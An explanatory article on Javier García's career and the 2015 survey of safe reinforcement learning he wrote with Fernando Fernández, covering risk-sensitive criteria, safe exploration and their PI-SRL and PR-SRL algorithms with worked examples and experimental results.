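# Javier García and the 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning

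## Who Javier García is and what the survey set out to do

Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where errors can do serious damage, such as making a robot fall, crashing a helicopter or bankrupting a firm. Javier García and Fernando Fernández, both then at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, surveyed this subfield in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They submitted the 44-page paper in December 2013, revised it in November 2014 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in August 2015.

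They wrote that safe RL algorithms "suffer from the lack of an established taxonomy". The oldest work in their main table dates from 1972, and by 2013 "risk" could mean the variance of an agent's rewards, its worst possible outcome, its chance of ending in a damaging state, or several other things. They offered a taxonomy as a starting point for researchers new to the area.

For practical reasons, García and Fernández also wanted algorithms that could learn on a real robot without damaging it. A policy learned in a simulator often works badly on the real machine, because heavy optimisation makes the policy rely on the simulator's simplifications.

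### García's career

García, whose full name is Francisco Javier García Polo, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Aprendizaje por Refuerzo para la Toma de Decisiones Segura en Dominios* (2012), at Carlos III under Fernández. It deals with tasks that have too many states and actions to tabulate, and with the damage an agent can do while it learns. He later moved to the University of Santiago de Compostela. In 2023 the university appointed him Profesor Titular, a tenured rank, in computer science and artificial intelligence at Lugo, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 21 de septiembre de 2023, de la Universidad de Santiago* (2023).

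Outside safety, he has worked on transferring what an agent learned in one task to another, on measuring how similar two tasks are, on robots that help assess elderly patients, and on market making (continuously quoting prices to buy and sell an asset). The publication list *Javier García* includes a 2026 article on market making.

The dblp bibliography's entry *Javier García 0001* also credits García Polo with papers on software processes from 2005 to 2014. Those are probably by Javier García Guzmán, a namesake at the same university. Consorcio Madroño's *Garcia Guzman, Javier* lists a 2009 chapter of his with the same three co-authors as one of those papers. García Polo's views on safety are known from his papers.

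### A helicopter that learns to hover

Throughout the survey, García and Fernández return to the example of a helicopter learning to hover. At each moment the helicopter is in some *state*. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes their own experiments with a simulated helicopter, whose state consists of 12 continuous numbers. The *agent*, here the control program, picks an *action*, which is a setting of the controls. The helicopter then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that is high when the helicopter is close to its target and very negative when it crashes. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state.

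The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩ of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. Because gusts make the helicopter's next state uncertain, T gives a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the helicopter got there.

Over a whole flight the rewards add up to the *return*:

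R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. By convention, R denotes both the reward function and the return. The survey defines the return as the *expected* sum, but in its formulas R has to vary from flight to flight, because several of the methods it covers penalise the variance of R, and an expected value has no variance.

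Ordinary RL looks for the policy π with the highest average return, max E_π(R). García and Fernández call this the risk-neutral criterion, because it ignores everything about the spread of returns except their mean. Suppose one policy holds the helicopter tightly on target and earns a return of 100, except that on one flight in a hundred it crashes and earns −500. Its expected return is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−500) = 94.

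A more cautious policy drifts a little, never crashes and always earns 90. The first policy still ranks higher under the risk-neutral criterion, even though it crashes once every hundred flights.

Raising the penalty for crashes can make the cautious policy win, but it doesn't rule out policies that sometimes crash. If a crash scores −1,000, the tight policy averages 89 and loses to the cautious one, but a policy that crashes once in a thousand flights averages 98.9 and beats it. For any finite penalty, some crash rate is low enough for the riskier policy to keep the higher average. That may be acceptable, and sometimes a heavy penalty is enough. García and Fernández point out that in the helicopter task of the 2009 RL Competition, crashes were penalized so heavily that the entry with the highest total reward must also have kept them rare. Still, the designer is choosing a tolerable crash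 rate indirectly, and may not know which rate the penalty implies.

A penalty also does little for an agent that hasn't yet received it. An agent that starts with no knowledge has to *explore* to learn, which means trying actions other than the best one it knows. The most common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. With ε at 0.05 and ten decisions a second, the helicopter gets a random command about every two seconds. García and Fernández warn that this can mean constant crashes. A random explorer has to enter a bad state before it can mark that state as bad, and a real helicopter can't restart after a crash.

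### What the definition asks for

The policy that comes out of training may be unsafe, and so may the training itself. The survey's definition covers both. García and Fernández define safe RL as the process of learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", and to do so "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

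Each "and/or" leaves a choice open. For the helicopter, the two together allow at least four different demands:

| | While it learns | Once it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable performance** | No training flight goes much worse than those of the controller it started from | The finished policy hovers acceptably on bad days, and not only on average |
| **Safety constraints** | Crashes over the whole of training stay under a limit, perhaps zero | The finished policy's chance of crashing stays under a limit |

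A method can meet one of these demands and fail another. In 2005, Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki published an approach that weighs the return against the probability of ending in an *error state*, a state that ends the task with damage. The finished policy steers away from error states, but the agent learns their probability from experience, so it has to visit them repeatedly, crashing each time if it flies a helicopter, before its estimate is any good. García and Fernández say that most methods of this general kind are designed to produce a safe policy in the end, not to explore safely while learning it.

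The 2009 competition had the same gap. The organisers scored performance after the learning phase, so crashes during learning did not count against an entry.

A method can also satisfy one row of the table without clearly satisfying another. When García and Fernández tested their own algorithm on the hovering task in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, the low and medium risk settings produced no crashes, but the helicopter flew rather poorly. This satisfies a constraint on crashes during learning, but it is hard to say whether it also counts as "reasonable" performance, because the definition sets no threshold.

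This breadth seems sensible for a survey, which has to cover work by people who meant different things by risk. But it also means that readers learn very little from the word "safe" until they know which demand a method was built to meet. García and Fernández acknowledge a version of this when they note that most of the approaches they review have different safety objectives and so arrive at different safe policies, which makes it difficult to draw up a common benchmark.

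The survey's coverage is wider than its definition of safe RL. Read literally, the first half of the definition requires safe RL always to maximise the *expected* return, but a large part of the survey covers methods that maximise something else, such as the return in the worst case. The coverage is the better guide to what the authors meant.

### Two branches and their overlap

The taxonomy first divides methods by whether they change what the agent tries to maximise or how it explores.

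- **Changing the optimisation criterion.** The *optimisation criterion* is the quantity that training is meant to maximise, ordinarily the expected return. García and Fernández distinguish four groups.
  - *Worst-case* criteria rank policies by their worst outcome.
  - *Risk-sensitive* criteria trade return against some measure of risk, with a parameter that sets the rate of exchange.
  - *Constrained* criteria keep the expected return as the goal but put limits on other quantities.
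  - A remainder comes mostly from finance, for instance value-at-risk.
- **Changing the exploration process.** Here the agent goes on maximising expected return but tries things out differently.
  - *External knowledge* can enter in three ways: as a head start before learning begins, as a set of demonstrations from which to derive a policy, or as advice from a *teacher* during learning. The teacher is a person or controller that supplies actions or information, and it need not be an expert.
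  - *Risk-directed exploration* uses a measure of risk to decide which actions the agent tries.

Researchers devised several methods in the second branch to speed up learning, with no thought of safety. García and Fernández include them because they turned out to reduce damage in risky tasks. One example is the winning helicopter entry from 2009, which began with neural networks that copied the policies of error-free teachers and allowed only slight changes to them.

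The two branches also overlap. The authors acknowledge early on that "the second category includes the first", since changing the criterion also changes the exploration. In the helicopter example, an ε-greedy agent takes the best-known action most of the time. If the designer changes what counts as best, say by subtracting something for the risk of a crash, the agent flies to different places and learns about different states. But exploration can change while the criterion stays the same, since an agent that starts from a teacher's recorded flights can still be maximising the same expected return.

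García and Fernández settle the matter with a convention. A method belongs to the first branch if it changes the criterion itself to include some form of risk, and to the second if it keeps the criterion and changes only the exploration. This rule is workable because one can usually apply it by looking at the formula a method maximises. However, it sorts methods by where the designer intervenes, which matches the columns of the table above only roughly. Most first-branch methods are meant to produce a safe final policy and most second-branch methods are meant to make the learning safer, but there are exceptions on both sides.

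García and Fernández acknowledge that, by the convention, constrained methods could sit in the second branch, since they still maximise the expected return. They put these methods in the first branch, which covers what the agent optimises, because they think adding constraints changes the criterion enough to count. Constrained methods can also make exploration safer, because the agent explores only among policies that satisfy the constraints, which limits its visits to dangerous states even if some of its actions are random.

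The same question arises with risk-directed exploration. One such method, by Clement Gehring and Doina Precup, gives the agent a bonus for choosing actions whose results are predictable. If the designer turned that preference into a constraint, the method would move to the first branch. García and Fernández add that it would then be a different algorithm with different results. The agent can forgo a bonus for a large enough reward elsewhere, but it must satisfy a constraint, or at least satisfy it with a fixed probability, regardless of the reward.

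## Changing what the agent optimises

The criteria in the first branch can rank the same two policies differently. Policy A returns 100 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Policy B always returns 80. A's mean is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 89, and its variance is 0.99 × 0.01 × 1,100² = 11,979. An agent that maximises the expected return chooses A.

### Preparing for the worst

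The most cautious criterion ranks a policy by the worst run that can happen under it:

max_π min_w E_π,w(R)

Here w ranges over the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that can occur under policy π. A scores −1,000 and B scores 80, so B ranks higher. It would still rank higher if A failed only once in a billion runs. Coraluppi and Marcus note in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* that all that matters about a trajectory's probability under this criterion is whether it is zero.

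Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the criterion into a learning algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just observed. Heger's Q̂-learning takes a minimum instead:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′) )

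An estimate can fall but never rise, so a single disaster fixes an action's value for good, however many successes follow.

Sometimes this caution lowers the average return only slightly. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, while another has 310 + 2γ for both. Giving up 1 on average improves the worst case by 266. But they also report that Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in 2003 on a grid with a cliff and random slips, and found that its pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett's compromise replaces the best next value in Q-learning with the mixture (1 − β) max Q + β min Q, where the minimum is over the agent's next actions, not over random outcomes. With β = 0.5 the method was about as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, though the agent sometimes reached the goal.

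Heger proposed another way to soften the criterion, by ignoring bad returns whose probability is below some level α. A scores 100 at α = 2%, because its disaster is ignored, but −1,000 at α = 0.5%, because the disaster still counts. Value-at-risk, a measure from finance, similarly sets a cut-off that returns fall below only with a given small probability. *Conditional* value-at-risk averages the returns in the worst part of the distribution. Half of A's worst 2% of runs are disasters, so A scores −450 on this measure.

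A second kind of worst case concerns ignorance, not luck. Suppose the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly but can name a set P of models that might be right. The criterion becomes

max_π min_p∈P E_π,p(R)

The agent still averages over chance outcomes within each model and assumes the worst only about which model is true. If A's chance of disaster is p, its mean is 100 − 1,100p, which is above B's 80 when p is below about 1.8%. A designer who is sure that p is at most 1.5% can choose A, whose mean is at least 83.5. If p could be as high as 3%, A's mean could be as low as 67, so the agent chooses B.

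In larger problems, the difficulty is deciding how much freedom to give the imagined adversary. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the common assumption that the adversary picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This keeps the problem solvable by a variant of standard dynamic programming. But it also allows the worst case to occur for every state and action at once, which, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), makes already conservative policies more so. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers several less pessimistic sets of allowed probabilities, including one called "lightning does not strike twice".

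This criterion does not necessarily make learning safer. In *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013), for example, the designer knows the set of models in advance and uses RL only to approximate a solution that would take too long to compute exactly.

### Exponential utility and the sign of β

The best-studied risk-sensitive criterion, with β as its risk parameter, passes the return through an exponential before averaging:

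max_π (1/β) log E_π(e^(βR))

The logarithm and the division by β convert the result back into units of return, so B scores 80 whatever β is.

Definition 5 of the survey states that positive β means risk aversion and negative β a preference for risk. For this formula, that is the wrong way round. To see why, write m for the mean return and expand for small β:

e^(βR) = 1 + βR + β²R²/2 + …

E(e^(βR)) = 1 + βm + β²E(R²)/2 + …

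Because log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …, the logarithm of the second line is

βm + (β²/2)(E(R²) − m²) + … = βm + (β²/2)Var(R) + …

Dividing by β leaves

E(R) + (β/2)Var(R) + O(β²)

An agent that maximises this quantity favours variance when β is positive and avoids it when β is negative. The exact formula gives the same result for policy A, which scores 61.4 when β = −0.002, lower than B, and 95.5 when β = +0.002, higher than B.

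García and Fernández print the same expansion just after the definition and read it correctly, as risk-averse for β < 0, but do not mention the conflict. The most likely explanation is that they drew on two conventions. Coraluppi and Marcus apply the same formula to *costs*, which the agent minimises, so a positive parameter penalises variability. Definition 5 also fits the survey's other risk-sensitive formula, which subtracts β times the risk. A programmer who took the sign from the definition and the formula from the lines below it would build an agent that seeks variance. Some recent work, such as *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), puts a minus sign in the exponent so that positive β is risk-averse for rewards too.

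As β becomes more negative, the criterion moves from the mean towards the worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus prove that the worst case is its limit over a finite horizon. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) interprets the criterion in terms of uncertain models. The agent acts as if an adversary could alter the probabilities but incurred a penalty for moving them away from their nominal values. With β = −0.002, the adversary's best choice against A is to raise the chance of disaster from 1% to about 8.4%. García and Fernández cite Osogami's result as an equivalence with the worst-case criterion but leave out the penalty, without which the adversary would have no reason to stop at 8.4%.

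They object that all these methods equate risk with the variance of the return. Equating the two is accurate only when β is close to zero. For A at β = −0.002, the mean and variance terms alone give 77.0, well above the exact 61.4, because they leave out the later terms, which account for how lopsided A's losses are.

Their other two objections are practical. First, the optimal policy can depend on time. Discounting makes later stakes small, and the exponential is nearly linear over small stakes, so the agent is more cautious early in a run than late in it, even in the same state. Second, there is a shortage of *model-free* algorithms, which learn from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. The survey names Borkar's version of Q-learning as a notable exception, but *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places that work in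 the setting of average reward per step, not discounted return.

For discounted returns, the gap lasted until Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, gave the first Q-learning-style algorithms. They use a formulation that Porteus published in 1975. It enforces consistency between stages and so avoids the dependence on time, but it isn't the same as taking the exponential of the whole discounted return. In their example, a risky action gives a reward of 1 per step and has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 per step forever. A risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, while their risk-averse agent values them at −47.6 and 0. Larger problems cause numerical difficulties because exponentials of returns vary so widely. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor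 Critic*, avoid storing the exponential values explicitly and report more stable learning on simulated robots.

### Subtracting the variance

The second kind of risk-sensitive criterion is a weighted sum,

max_π ( E_π(R) − βω )

where ω is whatever the designer means by risk. The classic choice, from Markowitz's work on investment portfolios, is the variance. Policy A then scores 89 − 11,979β, so B wins once β exceeds 9/11,979, or about 0.00075. Nobody has an intuition for a number like that, which is already a problem for a designer who has to choose it.

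García and Fernández object that variance penalises unusually high returns as heavily as unusually low ones. For example, a policy C that returns 80 with probability 0.99 and 1,180 with probability 0.01 never does worse than B and sometimes does far better. But its mean is 91 and its variance is the same as A's, so the criterion ranks it below B for any β above about 0.00092. They also note that variance can understate rare, severe losses. A policy that returned either 198 or −20 with equal probability would have almost exactly A's mean and variance, so the criterion would barely distinguish the two.

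Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) show in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that, over several steps, an agent that has done unexpectedly well may seek losses to bring its total closer to the expected value. In one of their examples, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. To get zero variance, it must choose whichever reward it did not receive in the first step, so that the total is always 1.

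They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is likely to exist. The proof uses a task that half the time ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through a series of states and must gain or lose a fixed amount in each. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. Finding choices that make them cancel means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem.

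### Danger that the return does not record

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, have a more basic complaint, that a policy's returns may contain no trace of the danger. They define risk directly, as the probability of ever reaching an error state, following a proposal that Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, had made in 2001:

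ρ^π(s) = P(the run enters an error state | it starts in s and follows π)

To learn this probability, Geibel and Wysotzki add a second signal that is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. A run can produce at most one 1, so the expected undiscounted sum of the signal equals the probability of an error. The survey's formula includes the discount factor γ, so it underestimates this probability. With γ = 0.99, a certain crash 100 steps away would count as a risk of 37%. Geibel and Wysotzki also discuss a discounted variant because it makes learning converge more reliably, but they distinguish it from the true risk.

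Their test case is a six-by-six grid. The 11 cells along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is diagonally next to the corner cell where those edges meet, and the other is in the opposite, safer corner. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability 0.21 it slips in one of the other three. It receives a reward of 1 for entering a goal and 0 for everything else, including entering an error state. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

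The worst-case criterion cannot distinguish between policies here, because the worst outcome under every policy is a return of 0. Variance is also a poor measure of danger. An agent that starts beside the left edge, three cells above the nearer goal, and steers straight for the edge will score 0 on almost every run. Its returns hardly vary, though it is nearly certain to end in an error state. An agent that heads for the goal has more variable returns because it sometimes succeeds. Its mean return is still higher, but if a designer kept raising β to make the agent safer, the agent would eventually prefer the edge.

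Geibel and Wysotzki instead maximise a weighted sum of value and risk,

ξV^π(s) − ρ^π(s)

which is the survey's formula with β = 1/ξ. Their algorithm starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, and raises ξ until the risk in some state crosses a limit set by the user, here 13%. The policy with the least risk had a mean value of 0.442 and kept every cell outside the error states below the limit. The policy that ignored risk reached 0.46 but pushed two cells over it. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that kept all the cells within the limit, so safety cost at most about 4% of the value.

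They note that when value and risk have the same discount factor, this method is equivalent to adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, about 1.6 in this case. This is the same kind of crash penalty that seemed indirect in the helicopter example, but here the designer sets a tolerable risk and the algorithm finds the penalty to match. The extra penalty would have to exceed 900 for policy B to be preferred to policy A, whose return already includes a loss of 1,000.

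Variance and worst-case measures fail to capture the danger in the grid only because its designers left damage out of the reward. In the hovering task, where a crash carries a large penalty, both measures would reflect it. But designers can leave damage out deliberately. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant whose return is its yield, and doubt that the same number should also account for an explosion that could kill people. In their main experiment, with a chemical feed tank, the reward depends only on how close the outflow is to a target. A policy that always holds the outflow on target has the best possible return and zero variance, whatever happens to the level in the tank.

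García and Fernández have two objections of their own to this approach. One is that the agent can learn ρ only by entering error states. If the true risk is 1%, a thousand runs will reach an error state about ten times and still leave the estimate uncertain by roughly a third.

They also argue that building risk into the action values distorts them, so the agent may become too pessimistic and misjudge the long-term value of its actions. They direct this criticism at methods by Mihatsch and Neuneier and by Geibel and Wysotzki. It applies well to the first, which gives extra weight to worse-than-expected outcomes while learning the values, but less well to the second, which estimates value and risk separately and combines them only to choose an action.

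### Limits instead of weights

A constrained criterion drops the exchange rate and sets limits:

max_π E_π(R) subject to hᵢ ≤ αᵢ for each constraint i

Each hᵢ is a quantity the designer cares about and αᵢ is its limit. With a 2% cap on the chance of disaster, both example policies qualify, and A is better because its mean is higher. With a 0.5% cap, only B qualifies. If the agent may randomise, it can achieve a higher mean than B under the stricter cap by choosing A or B with equal probability on each run, which gives a 0.5% chance of disaster and a mean of 84.5. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the best policies for such problems are generally randomised, but they restrict their algorithm to deterministic ones, partly to keep the agent predictable.

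The survey describes several kinds of constraint:

- The expected return must stay above a floor, or must do so with high probability when the model is uncertain.
- The variance of the return must stay below a ceiling.
- The agent must, with a set probability, be able to get back to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed this one, and it excludes crashes because a crashed helicopter can't return.
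- The task itself may supply the limits. A tax-collection system in New York State learned under legal, business and resource constraints.

García and Fernández consider the constrained criterion particularly suitable for risky tasks, but they list three drawbacks. First, the threshold is hard to set, and a bad choice is either too permissive or too strict. In the two-policy example, moving the cap from 0.9% to 1.1% changes which policy is chosen. This seems a smaller problem for constraints than for weights, because people can argue about a 1% chance of disaster in a way that they can't argue about a β of 0.00075. Second, these constraints don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term. A limit on an average still allows individual disasters, and an agent that is still learning may not know which policies satisfy the limit. Third, they object that these methods tie risk to the return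 or its variance, but this doesn't apply to the requirement that the agent be able to get back, or to a cap on the probability of an error state.

García and Fernández acknowledge that constrained methods could sit in the exploration branch. One standard way to solve a constrained problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives E_π(R) − λ(h − α). For a fixed λ this is the weighted sum again, with λ in the role of β, which supports their decision to keep constrained methods in the same branch as weighted sums. Geibel and Wysotzki use this approach. The survey classes their method as a weighted sum, though they set out to maximise value while keeping risk below a limit.

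The constraint that sets a minimum expected return is harder to classify. A policy that maximises expected return will meet any minimum that some policy can meet, so the constraint doesn't change which policy is best. It affects only the policies the agent tries while learning. By García and Fernández's convention, that makes it a change to how the agent explores.

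## Changing how the agent explores, and García's own algorithms

A better criterion helps an agent little until the agent can evaluate it. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent, for example, can't estimate its risk until it has crashed often enough. The second branch of the survey covers this early period.

### Why experience alone is not enough

García and Fernández argue that no agent can completely avoid damage in a risky task without some outside knowledge, because an agent relying on experience learns that a state is bad only after visiting it. Some of these states are traps, and an agent that enters one can no longer reach the best policy. Learning a model of the environment first doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can crash while exploring aggressively to make the model accurate.

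An agent can learn from near misses if its reward falls as it gets closer to danger. In the hovering simulator, the reward falls steadily with distance from the target, and a drift of more than 20 metres counts as a crash. A helicopter that has drifted 5 metres, and then 10, might therefore correctly infer that 20 would be worse without ever going there. The same inference would fail in the car-parking task that García and Fernández also use. The car loses 0.1 for each ordinary step and 1 for hitting a wall or an obstacle, so a car that passes a centimetre from the wall gets the same reward as one in the middle of the yard.

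Near misses are informative only where danger grows gradually, and the agent can't check that this holds everywhere without visiting the dangerous states. The designer has to assume it, and that assumption is outside knowledge. The reply therefore doesn't refute the argument, though it shows that the knowledge needn't come from a teacher.

### Ways of supplying the knowledge

The simplest method is to give the agent some knowledge before it starts learning. Song and colleagues chose good initial action values for an agent in a grid world, which drastically reduced how often it ran into obstacles. This protects the agent only until it explores beyond what the designer gave it and reaches states it knows nothing about. If the initial knowledge comes from another task, the agent also had to learn that task, perhaps unsafely.

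A second method derives the whole policy from demonstrations. Abbeel and colleagues recorded a teacher flying a helicopter, fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recordings, used RL to find a good policy in the model, and only then tried it on the real helicopter. The agent does its trial and error offline. However, the quality of the demonstrations limits how well the policy performs, and the agent may still meet a state that nobody demonstrated.

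A teacher who stays available during learning can help with such states. In some methods the agent asks for advice. Clouse's agent (1997) asked when its highest and lowest action values in a state were nearly equal, which Clouse treated as a sign of uncertainty. This works badly in a maze, where the true values are nearly equal because the states are closely connected. An agent that judges risk from its current state may also ask too late. In other methods the teacher volunteers advice. Thomaz and Breazeal's agent paused for 1.5 seconds at each step so that a person could send it a message, and Vidal and colleagues let a person punish a robot with a joystick button and then steer it to a better position. These methods need constant supervision, and people are inconsistent about when they step in.

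Risk-directed exploration needs no teacher. Gehring and Precup's agent keeps a score C for each state and action, which it updates by

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′( |δ| + C(s, a) )

δ is the gap between what the agent expected and what it then observed, and α′ sets the learning speed. C settles near minus the average size of δ. The agent picks the action with the highest Q + wC, where w sets how much predictability counts. The drawback is that the agent has to learn C too, so if C starts at zero, every untried action, including any that would crash the helicopter, looks perfectly predictable.

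### PI-SRL: copying a safe policy and then varying it

García and Fernández's own algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), is one of the methods in which the agent asks for advice. They described it in a 2012 journal article, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm needs a *baseline policy*, a safe but mediocre controller that also acts as the teacher.

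The agent stores what it learns in a *case base*, a list of states, each with an action and an estimated value. A new state is *known* if it lies within a distance θ of a stored state, and *unknown* otherwise. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states when the baseline policy is in control. They assign known states a risk of 0 and unknown states a risk of 1. A common approach to exploration, used in the algorithm Rmax, does the opposite and assumes that unknown states are as rewarding as possible, so that the agent will visit them.

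In the first stage, the agent copies the baseline policy, which serves as its teacher. The case base starts empty, so the teacher acts and the agent stores its actions. As the case base fills, the agent uses the action stored for the most similar state when it is in a known state, and calls the teacher only in unknown ones. In the car parking task, it hardly needed the teacher after 40 to 50 trials.

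Simply recording the teacher works much less well. When García and Fernández stored 600,000 cases from 100 of the baseline policy's helicopter flights, the copy kept crashing, because small errors added up and carried the helicopter into states unlike any in the recordings. In PI-SRL, the partly trained copy meets such states while flying, and the teacher's corrections add the cases it lacks. A case base limited to 49,735 cases was enough to fly without crashing.

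In the second stage the agent tries to improve on the copy. It first estimates the value of each stored state by running the copied policy. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. In a known state, the agent takes the nearest stored action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the agent is back in a known one.
2. When the episode ends, the agent ignores it unless its total reward came within 5% of the best so far.
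3. For each known state in a good episode, the agent computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), the amount by which the step turned out better than expected. If δ is positive, the new action replaces the old one and V(s) rises by a fraction of δ. Otherwise nothing changes.
4. The agent adds the teacher's actions in unknown states as new cases, and deletes the least-used cases if the case base is full.

The designer controls the risk through σ. With σ = 0 the agent never varies its stored actions, and with a large σ it often enters unknown states.

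The third step is surprisingly optimistic for a safety method. The value of a stored state can only rise, whereas estimates in Heger's Q̂-learning can only fall, so an action that did well because of a lucky gust can replace a better one. García and Fernández describe this kind of update as risk-seeking. PI-SRL instead limits risk through the small noise, the teacher and the rejection of bad episodes.

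### What the experiments found

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a helicopter and running a virtual company against five hand-coded competitors. They averaged the results over 10 runs and compared them with those of the evolutionary method that won the 2009 helicopter competition and of Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which uses a weighted sum of value and risk. Both methods also started with knowledge of the baseline policy. The comparison with Geibel and Wysotzki's method is weaker because García and Fernández had to adapt it to continuous actions and tried only three fixed weights for each task, whereas the original algorithm adjusts the weight to meet a risk limit.

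In car parking, the best total reward over 500 trials was 3,053.37, or about 6.1 per trial, compared with 4.75 for the baseline policy. The agent had found a shorter route on the other side of an obstacle, but it averaged 78.8 collisions over the 500 trials, or roughly one in every six trials. A much smaller σ produced no collisions but little improvement, while a σ ten times larger produced more collisions and less reward.

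The helicopter results were better. Rewards in this task are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| | Crashes while learning | Total reward, 5,000 flights | Average per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | None | (measured per flight) | −78,036 |
| PI-SRL, medium risk | None | −18.01 × 10⁷ | −36,020 |
| PI-SRL, high risk | Some | −7.57 × 10⁷ | −15,140 |
| Evolutionary rival | Significantly more | −7.13 × 10⁷ | −14,260 |

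The medium-risk setting was far from the best, but it still cut the baseline policy's losses by more than half without crashing, which is arguably the paper's most useful result for flying real helicopters. At high risk, PI-SRL crashed less than the evolutionary method but earned slightly less reward.

In the business task, PI-SRL at a high level of risk earned more than both methods it was compared with and had fewer bankruptcies. At a medium level of risk, it had no bankruptcies. Geibel and Wysotzki's method never encountered enough bankruptcies to learn its risk function.

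Learning moved the agent away from danger in pole balancing but towards it in car parking. The high-risk pole-balancing runs had 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and only 117 in the next 8,000, because the highest rewards are for keeping the pole upright and the cart in the centre, far from failure. In car parking, the shorter routes ran closer to the obstacle, so the known states moved towards it. If known states lie right beside error states, even a little noise can cause a collision before the agent has any reason to call the teacher.

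Another test shows how much the method depends on conditions staying the same. The agent learned its copy of the parking policy while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbed the steering. When García and Fernández raised this noise to 0.3, the car collided continually, even though they had set σ to 0 so that the agent added no exploration of its own. The parameter σ limits only the risk that the agent adds to what is already in the environment. García and Fernández describe PI-SRL as completely safe if the agent runs only the first stage, but this can hold only while the disturbances are no worse than those in which it learned.

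Choosing σ is also difficult. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the amount of damage is high. On a real machine, a designer who follows this advice may learn that σ is too high only after it has caused damage.

### PR-SRL: calling the teacher earlier

Even with a good σ, the all-or-nothing risk function can call the teacher too late. If the helicopter tilts further and further through states that still count as known, the agent keeps adding noise until the helicopter reaches an unknown state. By then, there may be no safe action left for the teacher to take.

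García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sharp boundary with a probability of taking advice that rises with distance. Their new algorithm, PR-SRL, adapts an earlier method in which an agent follows an old policy with some probability while it learns a new one. Here the teacher takes the place of the old policy. If d is the distance to the nearest stored state, the teacher acts with probability

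ϱ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(1 − d/θ) − 1))

With k = 6, the probability that the teacher acts is 0.7% at a stored state, 12% at half the distance θ, 73% at θ and 98% at one and a half times θ. A larger k makes the curve steeper and more like the old step. With k = 1, the teacher acts half the time even at a stored state, which leaves the agent little room to improve.

Unlike this equation, the one printed in the paper subtracts θ/k from the distance, although García and Fernández's explanation requires adding it. Subtracting shifts the curve the wrong way and would give the teacher only a 27% chance of acting at distance θ. Their measurements fit the explanation. With k = 12, the shift reduced the number of steps on which the agent mistook an unknown state for a known one from about 122 to 47 in a flight of 6,000 steps. It also increased the opposite error, which lowers reward but not safety, from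 483 steps to 739.

PR-SRL also drops the separate copying stage. It starts with an empty case base, so the teacher does nearly all the flying at first and gradually gives up control.

García and Fernández tested it on the helicopter and business tasks, again with 10 runs. With k = 6, the agent never crashed or went bankrupt, and its total reward was similar to that of PI-SRL at high risk. Failures appeared at k = 12. The absence of crashes in 50,000 simulated flights is strong evidence of safety in that simulator. The business evidence is weaker because it comes from only 1,000 episodes. Even if the true bankruptcy rate were one in 2,000, that many episodes would more likely than not include no bankruptcies.

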